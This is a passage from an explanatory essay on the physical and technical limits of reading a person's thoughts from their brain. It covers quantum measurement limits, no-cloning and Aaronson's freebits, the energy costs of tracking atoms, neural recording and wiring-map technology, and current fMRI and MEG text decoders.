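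The uncertainty principle places very little limit on knowing whether a neuron is firing. By Tegmark's estimate, about a million sodium ions enter a typical axon during a spike, and the voltage across the membrane rises from −70 to +30 millivolts. An observer can measure that voltage without tracking individual ions. The principle also matters less for heavier objects. The protein that forms a sodium channel weighs roughly ten thousand times as much as the ion, so locating it to 0.1 nanometres leaves its velocity uncertain by only about a millimetre per second. Synapse sizes, wiring and spike patterns are all far too coarse for the uncertainty principle to obscure.

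Quantum uncertainty hides the exact molecular motions that determine when a particular ion channel will open. If a neuron is close to its threshold, one channel opening slightly earlier might make it fire, and no observer could have predicted that from the positions and velocities of the surrounding molecules a microsecond before.

### What measuring the atoms would do to her

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, quotes a 1932 lecture in which the physicist Niels Bohr said that we would doubtless kill an animal if we tried to find out what each atom in its organs was doing. It is possible to put a number on this. Locating a particle to within Δx gives it a random kick of at least ħ/(2Δx) in each direction, which on average adds energy of

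(ħ/2Δx)² / 2m

per direction. Light atoms gain the most, and most of the atoms in a brain are hydrogen.

Measuring each atom's position to about 0.02 nanometres, the precision of the atomic description given earlier, adds about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules to each hydrogen atom. A brain contains roughly 9 × 10²⁵ hydrogen atoms, so the total is over 500,000 joules, enough to heat 1.4 kilograms of brain by more than 100 degrees Celsius. Even an ideal instrument would add at least this much energy. Doubling the allowed error in position cuts the energy to a quarter. Locating every atom to 0.1 nanometres heats the brain by about five degrees, which would probably be fatal, and locating them to one nanometre heats it by about a twentieth of a degree.

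In Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation of quantum theory, every particle has an exact position. Wiseman and Eisert (2007) point out in *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* that even if this interpretation is right, measuring those positions exactly would take unbounded energy and destroy the brain at once.

A superintelligence could therefore take one very fine atomic snapshot of the woman with the two job offers and might work out from it what she had been thinking, but taking the snapshot would kill her.

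### Copying an unknown quantum state

An observer can't get round this by experimenting on a copy of the brain that is exact down to its quantum state, because the *no-cloning theorem* rules out making one.

The simplest quantum system is a *qubit*, which has two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a *superposition*, a combination of the two written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Each measurement yields a single bit, and the rest of the information in α and β is lost.

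Now suppose that a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would have to copy the two basic states correctly:

|0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

Quantum mechanics is *linear*, which means that a process acts on a superposition by acting on each part separately and adding the results. So when the machine receives α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it must produce

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

But two independent copies of the original would be

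(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

The middle terms appear only in the second expression, and they vanish only if α or β is zero. The machine therefore works for the two basic states but fails for every superposition of them. People can copy computer files because a hard drive stores only the equivalent of |0⟩s and |1⟩s.

The proof makes no assumptions about instruments, so better instruments cannot get around it. Aaronson thinks this makes the theorem worth discussing. If someone says that copying a brain is impossible because its parts are too small or too numerous, an optimist can always reply that future nanorobots will manage it. An obstacle that would survive unlimited technology has to come from the laws of physics, and Aaronson knows of no classical law that would provide one.

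The theorem applies only to unknown states, since anyone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare another. It also allows an observer to copy everything about a brain that behaves classically, including the wiring and the spikes. Premise 2 is therefore false for the full quantum state, the top row of the earlier table, but the theorem does not refute it for the bottom rows. The theorem keeps the woman's thoughts private only if they depend on delicate quantum states.

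Physicists can move an unknown quantum state but cannot copy it. In *quantum teleportation*, the sender and receiver share pairs of particles in a linked quantum state. The sender measures the original together with her half of a pair, then sends the result as ordinary bits, which the receiver uses to recreate the state. Her measurement destroys the original state, as the no-cloning theorem requires. The bits are random and contain no information about the state. Even a machine that could teleport a whole person would therefore destroy the original, and its operator would not learn what the person was thinking.

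### Aaronson's freebits

Aaronson asks whether a machine could copy everything in a brain that matters to behaviour, leave the person unharmed, and then predict what they do as well as physicists predict the decay of a radioactive atom. The predictions could be probabilities, because physicists can give only the exact odds that an atom will decay in a given time. He argues that current science doesn't settle whether such a machine is possible, and describes what would have to be true if it is not.

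Aaronson starts by distinguishing two kinds of ignorance. Almost everyone would agree on the probability that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but there is no agreed way to put a probability on humans contacting an alien civilisation within 500 years. Economists call the second kind *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Ordinary quantum randomness is of the first kind. If the woman's choice depended on a radioactive decay, a superintelligence could give the exact probability of each outcome, and Aaronson does not think such randomness would make her free in any interesting sense. Latorre (2013) similarly argues in *Quantum Will* that a random event involves no weighing of options and so cannot amount to will.

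Aaronson looks to the initial conditions for a physical source of Knightian uncertainty. Anyone who knows a quantum state can calculate the probability of each outcome of any measurement on it. But if the state is unknown, and nobody can learn it without disturbing it, there may be no correct probabilities to calculate. He defines a *freebit* as a qubit for which even the most complete physical description possible involves Knightian uncertainty. It has to be a qubit because a superintelligence could read an ordinary bit without changing it.

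Few qubits would qualify as freebits. Suppose the polarisation of a light beam drifts in an unexplained way. If the light comes from a laser next door, a predictor can examine the laser, work out the drift and get the odds right without touching the beam. Aaronson calls the condition of the laser a *past macroscopic determinant*, meaning a large-scale fact that someone could have measured harmlessly beforehand and that fixes the odds of the later quantum event. A freebit's state must trace back to the beginning of the universe without any such determinant in between.

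His best candidate is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. He raises two objections to it himself. The hot gas that emitted the radiation may count as a macroscopic determinant, and someone shielded from the radiation deep in a mine would presumably have no freedom while there. A typical photon of this radiation also carries only about a fortieth of the thermal energy kT that every molecule in the brain already has, and wet skin absorbs such photons within about a millimetre. To influence a neuron, the photon's effect would have to be carried deeper into the body and greatly amplified.

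The next step is amplification. In Aaronson's example, a photon hits an electron in the brain and slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel. The channel opens and the neuron fires, causing other neurons to fire. Aaronson adds two conditions. First, the amplification must happen quickly enough. If the photon affects the woman's decision ten seconds later, it could plausibly be part of how she decided, but a delay of a year would make the connection absurd. Second, the photon must not also change something outside her brain that a machine could measure, because the machine could then use that measurement to forecast her choice without disturbing her.

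The picture would be false if people turned out to be as predictable as comets, if the amplification were too slow or had too many side effects, or if earlier macroscopic facts determined every quantum state that affects a decision. It would also be false if physicists found a simple description of the universe's initial state. Aaronson claims only that the picture is "sensible" and "falsifiable", and says he remains sceptical of it.

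Aaronson takes one objection more seriously than the rest. Suppose an intelligent computer program breaks ties by looking at the movements of a gerbil in a box. If freebits affect the gerbil's brain, nobody can give exact odds for what the program will do, yet it would be silly to say that the gerbil gives the program its freedom. The objection is that a source of noise inside the skull should be no different. He replies that one can remove the gerbil and still have the same program, whereas it may be impossible to separate a brain's noise from its thinking.

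Another objection is that Aaronson's argument would make the weather free too. Aaronson answers that a forecast already averages over a huge number of possible histories, so one more butterfly would hardly alter the *probability* of a storm in Shanghai next year. He thinks brains may be different because a neuron can be on the edge of firing, and because one spike might change the rest of a person's life. These reasons aren't very convincing. A neuron on the edge of firing is still surrounded by jostling molecules whose statistics are well known, and the more of this ordinary noise there is, the less a single photon can shift the odds. Large consequences don't make the odds incalculable either, since a coin toss that changes someone's life can still be fifty-fifty.

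Whether freebits could matter depends on whether the brain has what Aaronson calls a clean *digital abstraction layer*. It has one if a coarse-grained description keeps everything relevant to memory and thought, and the details left out only add noise with known probabilities. A machine could then copy everything relevant from the brain.

### Does thinking depend on quantum detail?

The main evidence that it doesn't comes from *decoherence*. A superposition lasts only while nothing in the surroundings carries away information about which of its alternatives is real. Once air molecules, light or water have bounced off the system in a way that depends on its state, the superposition is indistinguishable from an ordinary situation in which one alternative is true and nobody has checked which.

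Tegmark calculated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. In such a state, about a million sodium ions would each be on both sides of the membrane, in positions some 10 nanometres apart. A water molecule that hits one of the ions has a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, far smaller than that distance, so a single collision is enough to reveal which side the ion is on. For one ion this takes about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A million ions get hit a million times as often:

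10⁻¹⁴ seconds / 10⁶ = 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

The brain processes that Tegmark considers relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second.

Tegmark did a similar calculation for *microtubules*, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. The physicist Roger Penrose had proposed that they act as quantum computers and give rise to consciousness. Tegmark found that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

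*Quantum Decoherence Timescales for Ionic Superposition States in Ion Channels* (2014) objects that Tegmark used a simple model that ignored the real structure of an ion channel, and it cites other estimates for microtubules that leave some room for quantum effects. But even if Tegmark's figure for microtubules were too short by a factor of a billion, the superposition would last only a tenth of a millisecond. A reply to Tegmark with the same title as his paper, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), accepts rapid decoherence but proposes a theory in which thoughts act on the brain through quantum effects that decoherence leaves intact. This theory is closer to the interactionist views discussed earlier than to a claim about quantum computing.

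Wiseman and Eisert add reasons to doubt that evolution would have produced a quantum computer. Engineers can correct errors in a quantum computer only if each basic operation fails less than about once in a thousand tries, which is hard to achieve even in a laboratory, let alone in warm tissue. An animal would also gain little from solving the problems on which a quantum computer has a large advantage, such as factoring huge numbers.

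Quantum effects do occur in living things. *AI Impacts' Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports that robins seem to sense the Earth's magnetic field using pairs of electrons in the eye, whose quantum states stay coherent for at least 100 microseconds. Electron spins interact with their surroundings much more weakly than charged ions do. Rod cells in the human eye respond to single photons, although the retina does not seem to signal the brain until it has detected about ten. *Chaos in Humans* reports no known evidence of similar amplification inside the human brain.

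More recent work has concentrated on microtubules. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) reviews research on superradiance, in which linked molecules emit light more strongly together than separately, and notes studies of it in microtubules' networks of the amino acid tryptophan. Theorists are still pursuing the subject in papers such as *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) and *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026). But superradiance would bear on thought only if it changed when neurons fire, which would need separate evidence.

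Because of decoherence, whether a neuron is firing is an ordinary fact, which an observer can record without disturbing the neuron much. But decoherence doesn't make the next spike predictable. Wiseman and Eisert, who are sceptical about quantum biology, still argue that you could never predict exactly how your neighbour would respond, far enough in the future, if you kicked a ball into their yard. They expect the brain to be chaotic, so that uncertainty in its particles grows until it affects behaviour. They cite an estimate that quantum uncertainty would make the orientation of Saturn's tumbling moon Hyperion completely unpredictable after 20 years, and they expect a brain to take far less time. How much less depends on how fast errors grow in neural circuits.

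Quantum uncertainty may still be a small part of the practical problem. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* points to the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, with neurons firing several times a second, as a much more significant source of everyday unpredictability. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much, if any, of the apparent randomness of ion channels is quantum. Christof Koch, whom Aaronson quotes, said the randomness might come from quantum fluctuations or from thermal motion.

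This distinction matters less to an observer than it seems to. If thermal motion were purely classical, a superintelligence could in principle measure it and predict each channel opening. But as the sodium ion example shows, quantum uncertainty makes molecular motion in water unpredictable within about a picosecond, so the observer has to treat the jostling as random either way. The observer therefore can't be certain what the woman will do, but can still estimate the odds.

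### Maxwell's demon

AI Impacts also argues from the second law of thermodynamics that nobody can track the atoms in a brain. Under this law, the total entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, does not decrease. AI Impacts argues that someone who knew the motion of every atom could break this law. Since a superintelligence has to obey it, AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence cannot measure and predict the motion of atoms.

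In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell proposed a thought experiment in which a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, guards a door between two boxes of gas at the same temperature. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One box gets hotter and the other colder, apparently without any work, and the entropy of the gas falls.

In 1929 Leó Szilárd reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. The demon slides a partition into the middle and finds out which half the molecule is in. It then lets the molecule push the partition towards the empty half, like steam pushing a piston. This converts heat from the surroundings into useful work, up to

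kT ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

The demon seems to have gained this energy by using one bit of information. Szilárd thought that acquiring the bit must use at least as much energy as the demon gained. But in 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that some measurements need not increase entropy at all. Erasing the record, however, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. Charles Bennett completed the argument in 1982 by pointing out that a demon with a finite memory will eventually fill it and have to erase old records to continue, which uses at least as much energy as it has gained.

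On this account, the first step of the AI Impacts argument is wrong. A demon can know where the molecules are and still obey the second law, so the law does not forbid measuring them. Some philosophers object that Landauer and Bennett assume the second law in order to defend it, and Bennett later accepted the point. This objection does not help the AI Impacts argument, which also relies on the law. Experimenters have built small demons. In one, an electronic device detects single electrons and uses the information to cool a circuit, while the device itself warms by at least enough to offset the cooling.

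AI Impacts is right that a superintelligence could not *predict* the motion of atoms for long. But the reason is the uncertainty principle.

### The bill for a record of every atom

Landauer's principle does put a price on tracking atoms. Earlier estimates gave 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms in a brain and about 100 bits for the kind and position of each. Erasing one snapshot at body temperature therefore releases at least

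1.4 × 10²⁸ bits × 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 4 × 10⁷ joules.

This is about 12 kilowatt-hours, or the energy in a little over a litre of petrol. A superintelligence could easily afford that. However, the atoms move unpredictably within about a picosecond, so a running record needs a new snapshot at least that often. If the machine erases each one to make room for the next, the power is

4 × 10⁷ joules / 10⁻¹² seconds = 4 × 10¹⁹ watts,

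more than 200 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature, so a memory at 3 degrees above absolute zero would cut the power required about a hundredfold. A more efficient code would also help, because the measured entropy of water implies that about 4 bits per atom are enough. With both changes, the machine would still need over 10¹⁶ watts, several hundred times what humanity uses. It could avoid erasure by keeping every snapshot, but if it used 100 bits to describe each atom in the brain and ten atoms of memory to store each bit, it would fill more than a thousand cubic kilometres of memory every second.

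A sufficiently powerful civilisation might manage even that, since the memory can be far from the brain. The disturbance from the measurements is a harder problem because it heats the brain itself. Locating every atom to 0.1 nanometres once per picosecond would deliver about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts inside the woman's skull.

Spikes are incomparably cheaper. Erasing the 10¹⁴ bits per second of the spike record described earlier costs less than a millionth of a watt.

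## What instruments can record from a brain

The laws of physics would allow an observer to record every spike in the woman's brain using almost no energy, but no existing instrument can do it. Neuroscientists either record activity in a living brain or preserve a dead one, slice it and map how its neurons connect.

A recording shows which neurons fire and when, but reveals little about the synapses between them. A map of the synapses doesn't capture this activity, because the chemicals used to preserve the brain stop it and the charge across each neuron's membrane dissipates. An observer with a perfect map of the woman's brain might learn what she knew about the two jobs, but probably not which one she was thinking about when she died.

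Researchers can record neurons' activity and map their wiring in the same animal if they make the recording first. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over six days, then sliced up that part of the brain and mapped its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired data as exceptionally rare.

### Recording every neuron at once

In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) work out what it would take to record every neuron in a living mouse brain a thousand times a second. The brain has about 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres. At one bit per neuron per millisecond, that is 75 billion bits a second, which they round up to 100 billion. To keep the mouse healthy, they assume that the instruments may displace at most 1 per cent of the brain's volume and warm the brain by at most 2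 degrees Celsius, which allows about 40 milliwatts of heat. They call the volume limit a first guess and think the true heat limit is probably somewhat higher.

Electrodes are the oldest method and can record the timing of spikes to a fraction of a millisecond. A metal tip right beside a neuron picks up 0.1 to 1 millivolt when the neuron fires. But the signal shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with every 28 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of distance from the neuron, and at around 130 micrometres it is lost in background noise. Cutting the noise tenfold would extend the range only to 190 micrometres.

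About 100,000 electrodes would be enough to put every neuron in a mouse's brain within range of one. Each electrode would then pick up some 800 neurons, and software would have to work out which of them produced each spike. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that information theory limits the number of neurons that can be separated in one electrode's noisy voltage to roughly 100, and that software in 2013 could manage about 10. A mouse would therefore need 750,000 electrodes at the theoretical limit and 7.5 million with the software of the time. Even 7.5 million wires would fit in 1 per cent of the brain if each were 0.4 micrometres thick, and chip makers can easily produce structures that small. The hard part is inserting them without damaging the blood vessels. At 10 neurons per electrode, a human brain would need 8.6 billion electrodes.

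Optical methods use a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active, so a microscope can film many neurons at once. Most of these proteins respond to calcium, which enters a neuron when it fires. As of 2013, they could not separate spikes at rates above 50 to 100 a second. Brain tissue also scatters light, so visible light gives a usable image only to a depth of a few hundred micrometres.

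*Two-photon microscopy* reaches more than a millimetre by using infrared light, which scatters less. The protein glows only where two infrared photons hit it almost simultaneously, and this happens only at the laser's focus. The microscope therefore knows where the glow came from, however much it scatters on the way out. But each laser pulse carries about 0.1 nanojoules, and lighting up every neuron once a millisecond takes

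10⁸ neurons × 1,000 pulses per second × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts,

which is 250 times what the mouse can stand. The same sum for a human brain gives 8,600 watts, against an allowance of about 110 if one scales up the mouse's by weight. Other light sources would need far less. Tiny crystals called quantum dots absorb pairs of photons so readily that they would bring the mouse's figure down to around 100 milliwatts. A protein that made its own infrared light, as a firefly makes visible light, might need only a tenth of a milliwatt.

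Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) needs no surgery, but it tracks the hydrogen nuclei in water, which take at least a tenth of a second to settle after each measurement. In that time a water molecule drifts about 40 micrometres, which blurs anything smaller. A cube of mouse cortex 40 micrometres wide contains about six neurons. Functional MRI, the usual way to study human brain activity, falls far short of this limit because it detects changes in blood oxygen, which take a second or two and spread over about a millimetre. Ultrasound could resolve single cells at very high frequencies, but at those frequencies each centimetre of brain cuts its power by a factor of 100,000, and bone weakens it even more.

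Chips inside the brain could sit close to the neurons, but they need power and a way to send out their data. Radio tags sold in 2013 would have produced about 8 watts of heat if they had handled the data from a whole mouse brain. Radio transmitters also have to be about one wavelength apart to work independently. At 10 gigahertz that is 3 centimetres, and a mouse brain is only about a centimetre across. Infrared light and ultrasound have shorter wavelengths, so they would allow many more separate channels.

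One proposal needs no transmitters. Biologists would engineer each neuron to keep copying a known strand of DNA with an enzyme that makes more mistakes when calcium is high. After the animal's death, they could sequence the copies and use the mistakes to work out when the neuron had been active. But the enzymes gradually get out of step, so unless something resynchronises them, after a few seconds the record can no longer distinguish events less than 10 milliseconds apart.

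Only a few of these limits are fundamental. Thermal noise and channel capacity limit every device, and the drift of water molecules limits every scanner that relies on water. Scattering, by contrast, is a property of brain tissue that engineers can get around by putting light sources and detectors inside the brain. In 2013, Marblestone and colleagues concluded that every existing method needed to improve by orders of magnitude.

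### How far the instruments reach now

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons at once in small animals as they could 25 years ago. The table shows roughly what Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once while alive | Largest wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half | Whole nervous system |
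| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Over 70,000, once a second | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million, twice a second | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2%) |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny regions, in patients | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007%) |

The mouse recording covers over 1 per cent of the brain's neurons, but it takes only two images a second, which is much too slow to detect individual spikes. It produces 2 million measurements a second, and a full record would need 70 billion. Modern electrode probes detect individual spikes, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Proteins that respond directly to voltage may eventually combine the coverage of imaging with the speed of electrodes. One team used them to film 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva more than 200 times a second, though it has published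 data from only one fish.

Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings, and a probe that picked up 1,000 of them would sample one in every 86 million. That may still be enough to infer some thoughts, because neurons often fire in related patterns.

### Would recording change the thought?

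The neuroscientist Mark Humphries doubts that anyone could ever record a whole human brain with light. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, he imagines that scientists need to record a large fraction of the neurons while stimulating many of them, and that only light can do this. That much light would scatter too badly for them to tell individual neurons apart. They would also change the state they wanted to observe, because the light would heat the tissue, making some neurons fire and stopping others, and the lenses needed to reach deeper regions would cause further damage.

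This matters less for reading a thought than it seems to. Even at 8,600 watts, a human brain would take about 1.2 seconds to warm by 2 degrees, so an observer might just have time to capture a one-second thought before the heat disrupted it. Brains also tolerate some disturbance. The temperature of a rat's brain may vary by about 2 degrees during normal activity, and macaques have lived with 704 electrodes in their cortex. Those electrodes displaced less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the brain, though, so they are no evidence that displacing 1 per cent of it would be safe. If the recording made a few thousand of the woman's neurons fire early, she would very likely still be thinking about the job abroad.

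The most noticeable disturbance might be psychological, because a woman who has just had electrodes put into her brain will probably be thinking about the electrodes. An observer could read that thought correctly and still learn nothing about her thoughts on the jobs.

Prediction is more sensitive to interference. An observer who disturbs a person's brain on Monday can at best forecast what that person will do on Friday after the disturbance, which may differ from what they would have done if left alone. Humphries thinks neuroscientists could learn to predict behaviour from brain activity, and how interventions would affect both, without completely understanding the brain.

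### Mapping a dead brain

Researchers don't have to worry about overheating a dead brain, and they can take as long as they like to image it. To make a wiring map, they harden the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The FlyWire map of a female fruit fly's brain covers about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and correcting it took 33 person-years. A mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains nearly as many neurons, 120,000, but ten times as many synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. In a mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, they have fully checked 104 neurons among about 16,000 cells.

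In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of what it would take to map a complete mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human corrections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The estimate for corrections may already be out of date, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software makes some of the most important errors at least ten times less often, which brings the cost of corrections close to that of imaging, at least for pieces of about a cubic millimetre.

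A human brain has roughly 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's. At the speed in the Wellcome estimate, imaging a human brain within five years would take about 55,000 microscopes. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes) before compression, over a million times the size of the finished list of synapses and their strengths.

The cost of mapping a neuron has been falling fast, though, from about 16,500 dollars in the original roundworm project to about 100 dollars in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping every neuron in a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects a cost of around one dollar per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total down to 86 billion dollars. The actual cost could be higher, because human neurons are much larger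 than a fish larva's and harder to trace.

Even a perfect wiring map leaves out much of what a brain is doing. The woman's wiring would look almost the same whether she was calm or terrified. The map gives only an estimate of each synapse's strength, and it doesn't show most *neuromodulators*, substances such as dopamine that change how neurons respond to their inputs. Researchers have identified 500 to 850 peptides (short chains of amino acids) in the mouse brain, many of which carry signals, but they can monitor only a few in a living animal.

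*Expansion microscopy* can recover some of the missing chemical information. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel and swell it to several times its size, which lets them see synapses with an ordinary light microscope and mark particular proteins with coloured labels. One team has located more than 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain this way. But the tissue is dead, and its last pattern of activity is lost.

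### Are memories in the wiring?

Long-term memories don't seem to need continuous brain activity. During some operations, surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation until the brain is electrically silent. The patient can still recall long-term memories afterwards, so something in the brain's structure must have kept them.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists about which physical structures store long-term memories. Thirty-three specialised in how brains store memories, and the other 279 had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience. Of the 312, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses.

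The survey respondents were less confident that anyone could read those memories. Only 45.6 per cent agreed, and 32.1 per cent disagreed, that it would be possible in principle to recover one specific memory, such as a password or the way through a maze, from a static snapshot of a brain that included its molecules. The median respondent gave a 41 per cent chance that an ideally preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but opinion was split, with answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent.

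Many respondents thought that a snapshot would need other data as well; 46.5 per cent chose recordings of activity, and 43 per cent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. The second answer makes sense even if the synapses hold the whole memory, because an observer still has to find out what a given pattern of synapses stands for. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could yield a working emulation with the original's memories was 40 per cent without recordings from that brain while it was alive, and 62 per cent with them.

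These are opinions, and only 12.1 per cent of the specialists and 7.3 per cent of the others responded. Still, they make it hard to claim that neuroscientists agree on which physical details an observer would need.

### What nanotechnology could not fix

A superintelligence might build much better instruments, such as billions of microscopic machines that sit among the neurons. Marblestone and colleagues cite the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that no law of physics makes such tools impossible. Estimates of size and power support his claim for recording spikes. If the machines took up 1 per cent of a human brain, each neuron could have one about 5 micrometres across, smaller than a red blood cell. Dividing the 110 watts of permissible heat among the machines would give each a little over a nanowatt.

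That could be enough. A machine touching its neuron would receive a strong signal, so it could use a fairly noisy amplifier, which needs about 0.6 nanowatts by the paper's formula. Processing a thousand bits a second near the physical limits would take less than a millionth of that. Marblestone and colleagues also suggest a way to deliver the machines without surgery. Some immune cells can swallow objects 20 micrometres wide, and others can cross from the blood into the brain, so engineered cells might carry chips in.

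The machines would still have to enter the woman's head, because none of the methods in the paper could pick out single neurons throughout a human brain from outside the skull. A more sensitive electrode would not help much, because a neuron's voltage is lost among its neighbours' signals within a fraction of a millimetre. The machines could not record what she had thought the week before they arrived, though they might find traces of it in her memory. Quantum limits would also apply to their measurements of her atoms, and her blood would have to carry away any heat they produced.

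Measuring her synapses while she was alive would be harder than recording her spikes. If each of her 10¹⁴ synapses had its own machine, the machines could be at most about half a micrometre across, smaller than most bacteria. The machines could instead try to infer the synapses' strengths from which neurons tend to fire after which. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often fit many different models of the same circuit. To identify the right model, the machines would have to make some of her neurons fire and record how the others responded, which would add activity to her brain.

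## What has been decoded from brain recordings

Researchers have inferred words, scenes and simple choices from the small part of a human brain's activity that they can record. They use a *decoder*, a model trained to infer stimuli, words or intentions from recorded brain activity. Decoders are the main experimental evidence for premise 3, that a computer can work out someone's thoughts from the state of their brain.

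### How a decoder works

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published a decoder that turns functional MRI (fMRI) scans into continuous text. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, describe the method and try to improve on it. It has four steps:

1. Three volunteers each listened to about 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner. This gave the researchers brain recordings paired with the words that had produced them.
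2. An early language model, GPT-1, converted each stretch of the stories into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context.
3. The researchers fitted an *encoding model*, which uses those numbers to predict how strongly each small block of brain tissue will respond.
4. To decode a new scan, the program generates likely next words with the language model and predicts the brain's response to each. It keeps the candidates whose predicted responses best match the scan, then repeats the process for the next words.

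The method follows a rule of probability:

P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words).

The first factor on the right is the probability of getting this scan if the person heard those words, and it's the only factor that depends on the brain. The language model provides the second, the *prior*, which is the probability of the words before anyone looks at the scan. Other decoders convert recordings directly into words or pictures, but most also use a language or image model to fill in likely content.

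Researchers then test the decoder on new recordings. In some tests, it only has to choose from a list. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a test in which the decoder is given the time a word began and ranks 50 candidates, so guessing would put the right word first 2 per cent of the time. Picking one of 50 equally likely words takes 5.6 bits of information. If a machine already had the information that the woman with two job offers was thinking about one of them, it would need only one more bit to identify which.

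Open-ended reconstruction is much harder because there is no list of candidates to choose from. Researchers usually score the text by its *word error rate*, which is the number of words they would have to change, add or remove to correct it, divided by the number of words in the true sentence.

### Listening and typing

The 2023 decoder had a word error rate of 92 to 94 per cent, but it often kept the gist (news article in The Decoder, *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*). In one test story, the narrator did not know whether to scream, cry or run away, and then told someone to leave them alone. The decoded version also included screaming, crying and a demand to be left alone, but it attributed the demand to the wrong person. Exact wording is hard to recover because each fMRI image reflects all the words from a period of several seconds (d'Ascoli,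 Bel and colleagues, 2025, *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*).

At first, such a decoder worked only for the person whose scans had trained it, so it required hours of that person's cooperation. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, for the US National Institutes of Health, that participants could block even a decoder trained on their own scans. When they named and imagined animals or told themselves a different story, the decoder could no longer reproduce the story they were hearing.

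Later work has reduced the first obstacle. In 2025 Tang and Huth trained decoders on some people and transferred them to others by matching how both groups' brains responded to the same material, which could be films without speech. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) reports that transfer between speakers of English, Chinese and French improved decoding when there was little data in the target language.

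Neither result shows that a decoder can overcome deliberate distraction. A better decoder might not help much, because someone who is concentrating on animals is thinking about animals. But nobody can keep that up for a week, so an observer who records the brain permanently could wait until the person stops.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the skull, is fast enough to follow single keystrokes. Meta used it to build a typing decoder called Brain2Qwerty. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes the first version, for which 35 volunteers typed sentences they had briefly memorised. The decoder got 32 per cent of characters wrong with MEG and 67 per cent wrong with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, gives a slightly lower MEG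 error rate of 29 per cent, taken from the journal version of the paper.

Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe the second version in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. They recorded nine people for ten hours each while the participants typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate was 39 per cent, and The Decoder reports 22 per cent for the best participant. Unlike the first version, this one did not need the timing of each key press. Implanted electrodes are still much more accurate, with word error rates below 2 per cent for typing.

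Meta's Brain2Qwerty results are impressive but weak evidence about private thoughts. The useful signal comes mainly from the motor cortex, which controls the fingers, and the participants were trying to type a sentence they had just heard.

Each doubling of recording time improved decoding accuracy by roughly the same amount. Starting from ten hours, ten more doublings would require about 10,000 hours of recordings, or nearly two years of a person's waking life. Recordings from other people might replace some of those hours.

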